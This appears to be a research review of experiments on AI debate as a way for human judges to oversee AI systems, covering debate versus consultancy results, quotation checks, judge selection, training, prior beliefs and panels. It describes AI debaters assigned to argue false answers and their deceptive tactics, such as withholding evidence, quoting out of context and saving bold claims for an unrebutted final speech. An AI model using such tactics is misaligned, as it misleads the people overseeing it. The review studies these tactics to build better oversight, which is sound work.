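Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. For each speech, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates had three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech, while lone advisers could use 300. The 21 human judges read a finished transcript in half the conditions and could question the speakers between rounds in the other half.

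Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. The confidence interval for this difference is about 5 to 15 points, without accounting for repeated judges and questions. Debate did significantly better than consultancy both with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and with live questioning (p = 0.048).

Before this test, the researchers ran seven smaller experiments over five weeks, collecting 2,362 verdicts. They varied the debater model, its instructions, the number of drafts and the length of speeches. Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both, and accuracy in finished debates stayed between 86% and 92%. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on one particular set of instructions. But the experiments can't show which changes helped, because each used a new batch of 16 or 32 questions, and chance alone could produce a six-point spread.

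### What has changed for AI debaters

Michael and colleagues found that debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4 in mid-2023, but the model was bad at the task. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated something the judge had already seen, compared with 3% in debates between people. Judges also rated it lower than human debaters on engaging with its opponent.

About half a year later, a newer model with selected drafts produced the ten-point advantage that Khan and colleagues reported. The earlier debaters were weaker, which probably explains much of the change. In a later trial with two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, human judges were again less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo.

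Khan and colleagues also concluded that, with the models of the time, an experiment needed a hidden text to show a benefit from debate. When GPT-4 debated general-knowledge questions without one, LLM judges did no better than when they answered directly. Human judges, at least, can now benefit from debate without a hidden text. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, people's accuracy rose after such debates, but not after consultancies (49%, compared with 51% before). The figures of 78% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-4-Turbo are for debaters from 2023, so they are poor estimates for current ones.

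### What could explain the disagreement

| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Human debaters (2023) | AI debaters (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 14 writers | Same arguments, 10 writers rebutting | 19 people, most from a debate team | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The same 19 people | 21 selected and trained workers |
| Story | Open to the judge | Open to the judge | Hidden | Hidden |
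| Time per verdict | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | No limit | About 9 minutes on average |
| Genuine quotations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speeches per side | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average | 3 |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes | In half the conditions |
| Comparison | Excerpts without arguments | Excerpts without arguments | One assigned adviser | One assigned adviser |
| Correct with debate | 68–72% | 72% | 84% | 88% |
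| Correct in comparison | 72–74% | 75% | 74% | 78% |

(The nine minutes are an estimate from the total hours and verdicts across all of the AI-debater experiments.)

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why they found a benefit and the 2022 experiments didn't. Their judges could ask questions, their debaters had to be ready to defend a claim for as long as the judge remained unconvinced, and their judges couldn't consult the story themselves.

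**Questions from the judge** are the only one of these differences that any of the four experiments tested directly with people. Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy with and without them, but each condition had only around 240 verdicts, so they could have missed a difference of five or six percentage points. Debate still led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy when judges only read a transcript, so it can help without live questions.

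**More speeches** seem an unlikely explanation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and found that judges did best after one or two. The judges in both comparisons were LLMs, however, and people may follow a long exchange better than those models did.

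**Debater skill** probably matters, given the results with weaker models. But the 2022 writers were not obviously bad. Parrish and colleagues graded a sample of their arguments and rebuttals from 1 to 10, and the average was above 7. None of the four experiments showed people both weak and strong debaters on the same questions.

The time limit also looks like a weak explanation. In pilots for the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues found almost no difference between limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and most workers in the main experiment answered before the 90 seconds ran out. Allowing five minutes in the follow-up didn't produce a benefit either, though judges who could open the story may have spent the extra time reading it instead of the arguments.

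**Access to the story** is a more plausible explanation. A judge who can search the text needs a debater less, and a judge who is already right three-quarters of the time has less room to improve. Judges in the hidden-text experiments started with close to a 50% chance of being right and had only the debate to rely on. But the experiments that hid the story also changed the debaters, the judges, the number of speeches and the comparison, so none of them isolates the effect of access.

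**The comparison condition** may explain much of the disagreement. The 2022 experiments compared debate with the debaters' excerpts alone, a demanding baseline because the debaters had already found the relevant passages. If Parrish and colleagues had instead compared the full set of materials with the story alone, they would have reported a gain of 1 to 5 points.

Neither later experiment tested judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. This is a serious gap, because the quotations may help judges more than the arguments do. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the figure was 74%. A second debater can solve this problem by quoting the passages that the first left out, even if neither rebuts anything.

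Khan and colleagues tested an LLM judge with the arguments removed. It was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. If people behave the same way, debate helps them mainly by having two opponents select the evidence, and the arguments help the dishonest side. Debate would then be much less promising for questions with nothing to quote.

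An experiment could test this with four groups of judges. Two groups would see the story for a limited time and two wouldn't see it at all. In each pair, one group would get only the quotations and the other would also get the arguments. The experiment could use the 2,944 arguments that Parrish and colleagues published with their excerpts.

### Simultaneous or alternating speeches

Michael and colleagues had both sides write their opening statements at the same time, because the first speaker can frame the dispute and the second can tailor a story to fit what the judge has just read. The dishonest debater therefore had to commit to an account before seeing the honest one. After the opening, the debaters took turns, because this made the argument easier to follow.

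Khan and colleagues used simultaneous speeches throughout. Carro and colleagues, who had found in their 2025 experiment that speaking second gave a debater an advantage with an LLM judge, did the same.

When debaters speak simultaneously, they can't reply to each other until the next round. In a three-round debate, this leaves the final pair of speeches, a third of the text, unanswered. With alternating turns, only the last speech goes unanswered. A dishonest debater who knows this will save the boldest claim for the end, so it makes sense to ban new claims and quotations in the final round.

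The experiments with human judges did not compare simultaneous and alternating speeches, and the error analyses are inconclusive. Among the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to answer the opponent properly in 26% of those with simultaneous speeches and 21% (about five debates) of those with mostly alternating speeches.

In any format, the judge should see a round's speeches only when both are ready. Michael and colleagues did this because dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches.

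### Length limits

People seem to favour the side that gives them more to read. In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, workers were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an argument's answer for every ten extra words it contained, and 4.2 points more likely for each extra excerpt. True and false arguments were about equally long, so this favoured neither overall, but a debater rewarded for winning would learn to write more.

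A word limit prevents that only if it also covers quotations. Michael and colleagues set separate limits for the whole speech and the quoted part. In their pilots, debaters often wrote less than longer limits allowed and struggled to fit a complete argument into shorter ones. Khan and colleagues also set a minimum of 70 words for their AI debaters, because with only a maximum, one side could write twice as much as the other.

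The exact limit may matter less. In one trial, Khan and colleagues compared speeches of 80 to 110 words with speeches of 300 to 350 words, and accuracy at both lengths stayed within the 86% to 92% range found in all their finished debates. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. For a first experiment, 100 to 150 words per speech is a reasonable choice, partly because human debaters can keep up with AI systems at that length.

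Khan and colleagues did not control the total amount of text in their early trials, so debate might have won because its transcripts were longer. They then allowed the lone adviser twice as many words per speech as each debater, and debate still won.

### Questions from the judge

Letting the judge ask questions guards against a debate that never addresses what is confusing the judge, as happened in OpenAI's informal debate about complexity classes. Michael and colleagues saw a similar problem in pilots where the judge stayed silent and the debaters decided together when to stop. Honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been and stopped too early. At other times, dishonest debaters lured them into arguing the same point repeatedly.

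With live questions, judges still misread or misinterpreted the debate question in about four of the 24 debates they judged incorrectly in the main experiment (17%). Asking each judge to restate the question before the debate would be an easier check.

Judges' questions matter more in consultancy, where nobody else challenges the adviser. In feedback sessions, judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment worked out tactics such as asking for the text around a quotation, or describing how the other answer could be true and asking for evidence against it. If judges can't ask questions in the debates, the experimenter can keep the comparison fair by having someone else question the adviser. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for this when their human judges only read transcripts.

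The judge's questions can also help a dishonest debater. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters saw the judge's comments and current probabilities after each round. This feedback helps an honest debater see what still needs explaining, but a dishonest debater can use it to see which lie is working. An experimenter could let the judge ask questions but keep the probabilities private.

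### Checking quotations

Without verified evidence, a dishonest debater can invent a different story in which the false answer is true, and the judge has no way to tell. Khan and colleagues' software checked whether each quotation matched the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified or unverified. Of the judges who answered the survey, 81% said they relied mainly on quotations.

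The marks help only if judges pay attention to them. Khan and colleagues found that LLM judges given their first set of instructions trusted unverified quotations as much as verified ones. When they changed one side's marks from verified to unverified, the judges' accuracy stayed the same. The same test would work in a pilot with people.

Requiring quotations to match the text exactly also doesn't stop debaters from quoting out of context. The one-turn experiment let judges click through to the surrounding text, and a hidden-text experiment could do something similar by showing the sentences immediately before and after each quotation. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues examined and that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often by repeating one or missing a passage that would have settled the question. Warning debaters when they repeat a quotation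 would prevent some of this.

In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, quotations could not easily demonstrate the true answer. Experimenters can look for questions with this problem during screening and analyze them separately.

### Exposed lies

Michael and colleagues dropped the original proposal's rule that a debater caught in a single falsehood loses, because their honest debaters sometimes misread the story and judges couldn't always tell whether someone had lied. They asked judges only to decide which answer the question's writer had marked as correct.

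Judges usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie anyway. This occasionally hurt the honest side. In about two of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had pointed it out. In at least one debate, an honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. The softer instruction suits debaters who make mistakes, but Michael and colleagues expect the strict rule to become more useful as debaters improve.

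### Swapping positions

A judge may prefer whichever answer comes first. Khan and colleagues found that this bias was small in people who had read a transcript and larger in people who answered without one. An easy remedy is to have the software place the true answer first or second at random. Using AI debaters, Carro and colleagues went further and produced both orders for each of their 100 pairs of claims.

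In consultancy, the experimenter also has to decide how often each judge meets a dishonest adviser. If exactly half of every judge's advisers were dishonest, a judge who had believed the first several could guess that the next ones were lying. Khan and colleagues therefore assigned true and false answers at random for each consultancy. Some judges met more dishonest advisers than others, so they calculated accuracy separately for honest and dishonest advisers and averaged the two figures.

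### Live judging or finished transcripts

Finished transcripts are much easier to work with than live judging. Many judges can read the same debate, or each can read a fresh one, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, which found no loss of accuracy from using transcripts. In live judging with AI debaters, judges waited 30 to 60 seconds for each new round. With human debaters, live judging requires getting three people together, and Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results.

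Live judging is worth the effort when the intended use involves a conversation, or when a pilot shows that judges often misunderstand the debaters. With live judging, designers also have to decide who ends the debate. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the argument that decided the verdict. The researchers suggest requiring another round in both situations.

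Khan and colleagues chose a fixed length of three rounds partly to avoid this mistake. But debaters who know which speech is the last can lie in it without being rebutted, and Michael and colleagues want debaters to always expect another reply. A debate could run for at least three rounds and then stop at a random point. This would also work with finished transcripts, but it still has to be tested with human judges.

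## Choosing and training individual judges

A debate can fail because of its judge, even when the questions, debaters and rules are good. To try to prevent this, Khan and colleagues selected and trained their judges, and Parrish and colleagues kept the best half of those they tried out. Neither group compared these judges with unselected or untrained ones, so their results don't show how much the selection or training helped.

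### The superforecaster analogy

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals did. The superforecasters stayed accurate for years, although people picked for an extreme score usually fall back towards the average. They could work with little time and information, and they seemed less prone to cognitive biases than other forecasters. Their skill came from particular methods and habits of thought, and improved with practice. Among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still improved accuracy one to two years later.

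Researchers looking for good debate judges would likewise have to show that people who judge one set of debates well also judge the next set well, preferably one on other subjects. They would also have to show that training improves verdicts on debates the trainees haven't seen, and that the improvement lasts.

Judging also raises two difficulties that forecasting doesn't. First, forecasters can be scored once events show who was right, but the questions debate is meant for have no known answers to score judges against. Second, trained debaters adapt to a judge's weaknesses, so experimenters also have to test selected judges against debaters who have practised on them.

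### A study of whether skill is stable

A judge's high score in one round of debates is weak evidence of skill. Suppose judges are right in 75% of debates on average, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. After 20 debates each, the top fifth will score about 93%. On the next 20 debates, the same judges will average about 84%, even if their skill hasn't changed, because some of them were lucky the first time. If all the judges were equally good, the top fifth would still score about 88% in the first round, then 75% in the second.

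A workable study has 120 judges and 40 questions from one domain, such as hidden stories. The experimenter divides the questions into two sets of 20 that were equally hard in a pilot. Half the judges get the first set in the first session and the second set a month later, and the other half get them in the opposite order. Everyone reads the same finished transcripts and learns no results until the end, since feedback would train them. All the judges return for the second session, including those who did badly in the first. At ten minutes per verdict, the study takes 800 paid hours.

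The main result is the correlation between judges' scores in the two sessions. Even if skill is perfectly stable, this correlation will be only about 0.53, because 20 verdicts measure a judge's skill imprecisely. With 10 verdicts per session it would be 0.36, and with 40 it would be 0.69. With 120 judges, the 95% interval around 0.53 runs from 0.39 to 0.65. To see how much skill has changed, the experimenter compares the correlation between sessions with the correlation between two halves of a single session, adjusted for their shorter length. If the two correlations match, the differences between judges lasted the month.

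The experimenter can use the same data to test ways of picking judges that don't require an answer key. Irving and Askell suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time to think, or of known experts. The experimenter could score judges in the first session by how often they agreed with the majority, then check whether that score predicts accuracy in the second. This filter rewards people for sharing the majority's mistakes, so it needs a separate check on debates that most judges got wrong.

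Reasoning tests are another possible filter. In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people questioned a language model about specialist subjects. Their accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and skill at syllogisms (0.15), but not significantly with scores on a test whose questions tempt people into quick wrong answers. In follow-up analyses, numeracy and skill at syllogisms didn't predict accuracy either. But each person answered only four questions. If true accuracies varied by 10 points, even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with a four-question score at only about 0.4, so these tests may be more useful than the correlations suggest.

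### A study of whether skill carries over

Experimenters can then invite all 120 judges to judge 20 debates in a second domain that makes different demands, such as contract law. Some judges may do well there because they know some law, so each judge also answers a few separate legal questions without a debate. Irving and Askell stress that judging ability isn't the same as knowledge. Expertise often doesn't carry over to other subjects, but the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over.

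Imprecise scores also weaken the correlation between domains, and the experimenter can correct for this:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability in domain 1 × reliability in domain 2)

Reliability here is the correlation there would be between two sessions in the same domain if skill didn't change. If reliability is 0.53 in both domains and the observed correlation between the domains is 0.27, the true correlation is about 0.5. Detecting an observed correlation of 0.27 with 80% power takes about 105 judges, so the study could lose 15 judges and still have enough. It would show that some skill carries over, but not how much, because the interval for the true correlation would be roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

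A true correlation of 0.5 would be modestly useful in practice. The top fifth of judges in the story debates are about nine points better than average at those debates, but they would be only about five points better than average at the legal ones. Experimenters would then have to test judges again in each new domain, which is impossible for the questions debate is ultimately meant for.

### A study of whether training helps

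This study needs new judges, randomly assigned to four groups that each spend about three hours on preparation:

- The practice group judges debates and sees the correct answer after each one, along with the passage that should have settled the matter.
- The argument-mapping group learns to draw a debate as a diagram of claims, supporting reasons and objections, and to mark the objections that nobody answered.
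- The warning group studies examples of dishonest tactics, such as evading a question, shifting the meaning of a word or quoting out of context.
- The control group judges the same practice debates as the first group but gets no feedback.

The control group is needed because reading debates for three hours may improve judges even without teaching. A week later, everyone judges 20 new debates on questions and texts that didn't appear in the training. A second test six months later would show whether any benefit lasts.

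Warning judges about dishonest tactics may also make them distrust honest debaters. For example, a judge who has learned to distrust jargon may turn against an honest debater who needs a technical term. The test should therefore include debates where the dishonest side uses a tactic from the warnings, debates where the honest side does something that resembles one, and debates with a dishonest tactic that no group has studied. If the warned group improves only on the first kind, it has learned to spot only the tactics in the warnings, and debaters can switch to others.

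With three comparisons against the control group, Holm's correction sets the first significance threshold at 0.05/3. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% then takes about 391 independent verdicts per group. If each judge gives 20 verdicts, and verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, the experiment needs 39 judges per group, or 156 in all. Detecting a rise of five points would take about 650 judges in all. An experimenter who can't recruit that many should use a pilot to choose the most promising kind of training and test only that one.

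Advice alone may not be enough. Recchia and colleagues gave everyone in their first experiment tips on questioning the model, such as presenting each answer as a separate true-or-false question and restarting the conversation between questions. The participants still did worse than the model did when it answered directly. Because everyone got the tips, the experiment can't show whether the tips helped.

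### Selecting for skill without selecting for an outlook

A selection test on disputed subjects can pick out people with a particular set of opinions instead of good judges. Suppose two groups with opposite outlooks judge equally well. Each is right 80% of the time when the true answer fits its outlook and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If the true answer fits the first group's outlook on 15 of 20 test questions, that group averages 75% and the other averages 65%. A cut-off at 70% would admit mostly people from the first group.

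The simplest remedy is to balance the questions so that the correct answer fits each outlook equally often, which gives both groups 70%. This won't be possible on some subjects, because one side is wrong about most of the facts. In those cases, the experimenter can rank judges within each group and take the best from both. Selecting judges by how much they improve between their first answer and their verdict favors people who start out wrong, because they have more room to improve.

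Choosing experts doesn't avoid the problem either. Irving and Askell note that expertise may reduce bias, but that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Selecting people for well-written explanations favours fluent writers, who may not be good at spotting lies.

### Payment, time pressure and fatigue

Recchia and colleagues provide only weak evidence on the common assumption that paying for accuracy improves it. In their first experiment, they told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect on accuracy. But the incentive was remote. Participants could earn the bonus only if a language model imitating their strategy for questioning the model would do at least ten points better on other questions, and nobody earned it.

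Their second experiment, in which people spent about 20 minutes checking an AI system's answer online, offered a more direct reward. The first 67 participants got $17.50 per question whether or not they were right. The other 39 could also earn $15 for a correct answer. Participants who did the research without AI guidance were 74% accurate under both schemes. Those with guidance were 72% accurate without the bonus and 75% accurate with it, but the instructions changed at the same time, so the bonus may not be the cause. Large bonuses therefore don't reliably make up for a hard task. For a debate experiment, it makes sense to pay judges for their time, so that they don't lose money by reading carefully, and to add a bonus based on the accuracy of their stated probabilities.

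More time doesn't necessarily make judges less biased. *Reasoning about climate change* reports that extra time to deliberate affected how people judged arguments against climate change but had no significant effect on how they judged arguments for it. The first result fits the idea that deliberation brings people's judgements into line with their existing beliefs. The results may differ because participants had already met the arguments for climate change and formed a view of them. If so, time limits may matter more in debates about unfamiliar subjects. An experimenter can test this by randomly giving judges five or fifteen minutes for the same transcripts.

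Fatigue is hard to separate from practice because judges may get both more tired and more skilled during a session. If accuracy stays level over 20 debates, the two effects may have cancelled out. Giving each judge the debates in a different random order keeps tired judges from always getting the same questions. Splitting the debates into four sittings of about an hour, with five debates in each, would also let the experimenter compare the end of one sitting with the start of the next. A drop in accuracy that disappears after a break is probably due to fatigue.

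### What judges already believe

Selection and training may still leave judges with strong opinions about the question. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked people how far they agreed with eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then had them rate the quality of one argument for each claim. People could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the conclusion. In the first of the three experiments, the effect of belief was about three times as large as the effect of argument quality, according to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

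The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants preferred the version that matched their own politics.

A follow-up with 112 people, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones on a six-point scale, and each extra point of agreement with the conclusion, on a seven-point scale, raised the rating by 0.20. A reader who agrees with a conclusion 3.4 points more strongly than another reader will therefore rate a self-contradictory argument for it about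 as highly as the other reader rates a good one. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) also found that prior attitudes affected ratings of identical arguments when 840 UK adults rated arguments about immigration.

These results don't show that people can't judge debates, because participants rated single, unrebutted arguments about political opinions, not questions with known answers. The comparison also depends on how bad the bad arguments were. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues add that it can be rational to let prior beliefs influence a rating, since someone with good grounds for a conclusion has some reason to trust an argument for it. Still, the results mean that in a debate experiment, asking judges which debater argued better is a poor substitute for checking whether their verdicts are correct.

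### Debates about disputed claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether an opponent helps judges who hold such beliefs. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. They surveyed 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

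There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies. In both, GPT-4o argued for assigned answers over three rounds and could cite reliable and misleading web sources. Judges could ask questions and gave an answer before and after each session.

| Judges | Debate, before → after (% correct) | Consultancy, before → after (% correct) | Debate's final lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 |
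| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 |

Accuracy rose by about seven points after debates among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues conclude that mainstream judges benefited most, because debate's lead over consultancy was significant only for them. That lead was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.13).

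Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 23% of consultancies but 9% of debates. Debate had no clear advantage in correcting confident mistakes. Among all judges who began at least 70 out of 100 confident in a wrong answer, a third switched to the right one after a debate and 42% did after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

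The experiment is a weaker test of stubborn false beliefs than the groups' names suggest. Before any discussion, sceptics were right about the individual claims almost as often as mainstream judges were, so their general views can't have misled them much on these questions.

The comparison with consultancy is also flawed, because some of debate's lead may come from better or more practised judges. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Randomly assigning the selected judges to debate or consultancy would have avoided this problem, which a selection study also has to solve.

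### When the AI system supplies the prior belief

Judges can also form a belief because an AI system has just told them the answer. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 75%.

In the first experiment, half the participants read an argument for each answer before they talked freely with the model. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who went straight to the conversation, but the difference between the two groups' improvements wasn't significant. Reading the arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read them were more accurate on questions the model got wrong. However, their stated probabilities were less accurate overall, probably because trusting the model confidently improves accuracy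 when it is right three times out of four.

The second experiment gave people better conditions for checking. Its 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, they read a long answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. The group with the list was 73% accurate and the group without it was 74% accurate. The list may have failed to raise accuracy partly because many of its questions weren't useful. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help.

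After researching the AI system's answer for 20 minutes, participants in both groups were more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People who find that some of an answer's claims are true may come to trust its conclusion too. The research helped somewhat, since confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, but participants were no more accurate than if they had always agreed with the system.

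Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, about twice what chance would produce. The standard deviation was only 4 to 6 points in the two groups that saw the AI answer, presumably because people who follow the same adviser get similar scores. Ten people are too few to say much about skill, but the difference suggests that a selection test should not show judges an AI system's preferred answer, because good and bad judges may then get similar scores.

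Experimenters can easily hide the answer from judges, but this may be impossible in practice because someone evaluating whether an AI system is safe can usually guess what it would say about itself. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect and suggest testing oversight methods on judges who have already heard the system's view.

### Where the findings agree, and what remains untested

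All these experiments suggest that people evaluate new arguments in light of their existing beliefs, whether those are political or come from an AI system, but that better evidence still has some influence. Hearing both sides seems most useful when a single adviser would have been wrong, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues and the first one by Recchia and colleagues. Debate can also correct false beliefs. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, most judges started out wrong, and accuracy rose.

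None of these experiments tested whether the best judges stay the best, whether they are also the best in another subject, or whether training makes people better at judging new debates. The 48-question experiment by Recchia and colleagues covered several subjects, so its data could give a first indication of whether skill carries over between subjects, but the participants' reliance on the same AI answers would hide much of their own skill. Experimenters should first test whether the best judges stay the best. If judges' scores in one month don't predict their scores in the next, there is no lasting skill to select for, and the money would be better spent on training.

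## Combining several judges

A panel of judges might be reliable enough even if no single judge is. Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that superforecasters did even better in teams. A panel could vote, discuss the answer, or use something like the Delphi technique, in which forecasters give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

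### When a majority does better than one judge

The usual argument for panels is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each of n judges is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability

P = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. With seven judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chances that exactly four, five, six or seven of them are right are 29%, 26%, 13% and 3%. The majority is therefore right 71% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time.

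| Accuracy of each judge | 3 judges | 7 judges | 15 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 29% | 21% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 79% |
| 70% | 78% | 87% | 95% |

These figures assume that the judges' errors are independent. If all seven judges make the same mistakes, their majority is no better than any one of them. A majority can even be less accurate than a single judge. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on easy debates and 30% of the time on misleading ones, and half the debates are of each kind. A single judge is right 60% of the time overall. The majority of seven judges is almost always right on the easy debates but right on only 13% of the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is 56%.

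*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that voters' independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. Debate is an example, because the transcript that informs all the judges can also mislead all of them.

Voting may also be less useful for training than the table suggests. Random errors already tend to cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of verdicts, and voting doesn't correct errors that the judges share. Discussion could do more, because one judge may notice what the others missed and explain it to them.

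### Ways to reach a joint verdict

A majority vote counts every verdict equally, while a confidence-weighted vote gives more weight to surer judges. If two judges choose one answer with confidence ratings of 40 and 45, and a third chooses the other with a rating of 95, the third judge's answer wins the weighted vote by 95 to 85.

When judges report calibrated probabilities and their errors are independent, the best weight for a verdict is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being right. This weight is 0.41 for a judge who is 60% sure and 2.20 for one who is 90% sure, so one judge at 90% outweighs five at 60%. But judges tend to be overconfident when they report high probabilities. A dishonest debater could also win a weighted vote by making one or two judges certain, even if the rest have doubts.

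Judges can also discuss the case before giving their final answers. The experimenter can then take a vote or require them to agree on one answer. Requiring agreement gives a judge who has found the decisive flaw a reason to keep arguing, but it also gives a judge who is alone in being right a reason to give up.

### One minute of discussion in groups of five

The best-known evidence for short discussions comes from a live event in Buenos Aires, described in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). First, 5,180 people individually answered eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

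The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave 49% less error than averaging the first answers of all 1,400 people in the sample. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students, and four of the student groups together did better than the whole crowd of 5,180.

The four undiscussed questions served as a control for the effect of answering twice. On those questions, averaging people's second answers reduced the error by less than 3%. The researchers also calculated the answers the groups would have given under each of seven simple rules, such as taking the median, weighting answers by confidence or adopting the most confident member's answer. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. The students said afterwards that they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together.

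But one group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers, and the average of two groups' agreed answers was no more accurate than the average of their ten members' first answers. The advantage appeared only when the researchers combined at least three groups. Discussion made the answers within each group more similar but increased the differences between groups, so averaging across groups cancelled out more of the error. An experimenter who wants this benefit for debates would need three or four separate panels of five for each debate, which is 15 to 20 judges in total.

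It is also unclear whether the result holds for debates. Errors in guesses at a number can cancel because some guesses are too high and others too low, but someone choosing between two answers is either right or wrong. The groups in Buenos Aires could also pool what five people happened to know, whereas debate judges have mostly learned what they know about the question from the same transcript, in which one of the two debaters was trying to mislead them.

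### Five conditions with human judges

In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues tested panels on actual debates. They analyzed responses from 507 people recruited online. Each person took part in one of five conditions, all of which used the same 100 pairs of claims about ten little-known technologies. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech, and was also the only adviser in the consultancies.

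Participants first chose between the true and the false general belief about their topic. The researchers randomly dropped some responses from the larger group to keep the two groups about equal. Participants then chose between two specific claims and rated their confidence. After reading a debate or questioning an adviser, they chose again.

In one condition, the final question was about a different claim on the same topic. In another, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes after giving their second answers, while a researcher posted neutral prompts. In the hybrid condition, each participant chatted with two LLMs assigned to opposite answers, without being told what they were talking to.

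| Condition | Judges | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two LLMs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

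(These groups add up to 493, slightly fewer than the total of 507.)

After correction for multiple tests, the only significant change in the table is the 16-point rise after debate (p = 0.028). People changed their minds more often in consultancies (43%) than in these debates (25%), but about as often away from the truth as towards it. Their average confidence also rose more in consultancies (from 57 to 73) than in debates (from 58 to 68).

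Discussion had a similar effect. After the human discussions, 7 of the 127 judges switched to the wrong answer and 6 switched to the right one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A rough 95% interval for the change in accuracy is −6 to +5 percentage points, ignoring the influence that people in the same room had on each other. These short discussions are therefore unlikely to have helped much. A larger benefit is possible for the hybrid discussions, where the interval is about −4 to +10 points.

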